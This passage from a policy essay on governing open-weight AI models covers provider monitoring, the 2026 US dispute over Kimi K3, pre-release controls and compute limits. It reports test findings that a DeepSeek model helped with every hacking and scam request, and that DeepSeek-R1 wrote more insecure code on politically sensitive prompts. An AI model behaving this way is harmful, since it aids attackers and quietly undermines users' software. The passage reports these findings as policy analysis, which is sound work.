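The companies that run models for others can do more, and sooner. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a model, and finds that large providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them. Ansari's ratings of these methods assume a cooperative provider and a user of low to medium skill. Ansari finds none of them adequate against a state that runs the models itself, and treats self-hosting as a gap in coverage. A self-hoster is both provider and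 user, so the person being monitored would also control the monitoring software.

Model hubs can do little once people have copied a model, but a host that refused to run K3 would force most of its customers to go elsewhere. US officials discussed measures including legal liability for hosts after K3 appeared.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on the 27th. Between these dates, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that parts of the US government wanted to revive four ideas from the previous year:

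- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, so that Americans would need a licence to deal with them.
- Security agencies could publish a warning that would discourage companies from using the models.
- An executive order could allow US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains against the models.

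Officials who opposed regulation had blocked all four in 2025, but some of those officials had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and many smaller companies signed it, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon joined later. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, prevent dependence on one supplier and give defenders models as capable as those attackers use. They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask the government to expand access to computing power and avoid premature restrictions. The letter doesn't mention China, although the measures under discussion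 were all about Chinese models.

Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and measures against Chinese companies that train on the output of American models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with K3, so it has a commercial interest in the measures against Chinese companies. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, because they rent out chips or build products on cheap open models.

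Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that any developer, American or Chinese, should have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the US market. The essay treats the accusation that Moonshot copied Anthropic's Fable 5 as weak. Moonshot denies it, and the researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have made much difference. The essay is less reliable on how much support testing has. It quotes the industry letter as accepting "proportionate safeguards", a phrase that does not appear in the version Microsoft posted. Tech Policy Press also published an argument against both a ban and an exemption for open models.

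Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* goes further. It also begins with testing, and proposes giving CAISI $60 million a year to do it. But it expects Chinese models to fail, and would then have the Commerce Department bar US companies from hosting them. The two precedents are a 2024 ban on the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software and a 2025 rule on Chinese technology in connected cars. The evidence includes CAISI tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. The security company CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write severely insecure code when the prompt touched on subjects politically sensitive in China.

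Self-hosting addresses only some of these concerns. No data goes to China, and the developer can't change the model remotely. But the tendency to write insecure code and the political bias are in the weights, so every copy has them until someone trains them out. A ban on hosting would leave self-hosters with the same flawed models.

China's embassy in Washington said that politicizing technology would stifle progress and that Beijing would protect its companies' rights. Experts quoted in the state newspaper *Global Times* said that a ban would expose weaknesses in American AI without stopping China's progress (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). The House Homeland Security Committee and a second congressional committee, which investigated the use of Chinese models, instead describe open releases as a deliberate strategy, backed by state money, to make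 other countries dependent.

By December, the US government had decided very little about the models themselves. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, an 18 November Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, described a plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the plan had much support, and officials had so far taken no action against Chinese AI companies. The remote access rule came into force on 19 November, but it governs chips rather than models. On 2 December, a software industry group was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

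### Control before release

If no later rule can reach the owner of four Macs, the time to prevent harm is before the weights are public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible. No government could have K3 switched off worldwide, as happened to two closed models in June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

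Controlling models before release doesn't require banning open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which developers publish more capable models only after showing that the models are safe enough, and withhold them where there is a credible threat of misuse.

The main difficulty is that every country with a capable developer would have to take part, because anyone can download a model once it is released. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules against open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. This is a strong objection to the United States acting alone, but a weaker one to an agreement with China, which already requires developers to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. China therefore has a legal process for reviewing models, but the regulator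 checks for forbidden political content and would have to test for other things.

Pre-release tests, like OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, also have the weakness that people can later apply better methods to the same weights.

### Compute as a limit on scale

Another response is to accept that individuals will run capable models and focus governance on large operators. Only they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and they can't easily hide that much hardware. Registration, export controls and identity checks work better on operators of this size. Ord's argument supports this view, because the more a model's ability depends on computing power during use, the less a slow private copy can do.

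Falling costs make compute governance harder. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of GPT-3.5-level answers fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. At that rate, a task that takes a thousand servers today would take about four in two years. The decline may be slower for harder tasks, and more expensive memory is currently raising costs, but people could still do more each year with hardware below a fixed threshold.

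Some kinds of harm don't require scale. One successful break-in at a bank can be enough. States are the operators best able to assemble thousands of chips in secret, and they are also the ones Ansari's methods handle worst. Limits on computing power are therefore most useful against companies and criminal groups that need to do something many times.

### The costs of restriction

Gomes argues that restricting open weights could make the world less safe as well as less equal. Few countries could replace the models with their own. Public cloud regions exist in only 39 countries, and only 30 of those offer AI processors. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. For most other governments, downloading a model is the most realistic way to have one that no foreign company can switch off. Anthropic's shutdown in June,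 two months after the paper, shows the concern is reasonable.

Gomes also expects restrictions to push people towards unofficial copies, smuggled chips and providers in countries with weaker rules, where regulators would see less than they do now.

The evidence for this second claim is indirect. Chip smuggling shows that people evade export controls, but a ban on publishing new weights would leave no file to smuggle unless someone stole it. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% of whom knew or suspected that staff used prohibited AI tools. Those tools were public services such as chatbots, and employees who use them against the rules are not much like people who would buy servers to run a banned model. Some users would surely look for alternatives, but the survey can't show how many would, or how capable those alternatives would be.

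The argument about access is better founded, and the hardware evidence strengthens it. Sparse and quantized models now run on machines that a ministry or university anywhere could buy. A rule limited to the most capable releases would leave those models available, but it would still widen the gap between countries that have their own frontier systems and those that don't.

Gomes proposes regulating open models through safeguards built into chips, with regional authorities checking compliance. For at least the next five years, most of the world's chips would lack these safeguards.
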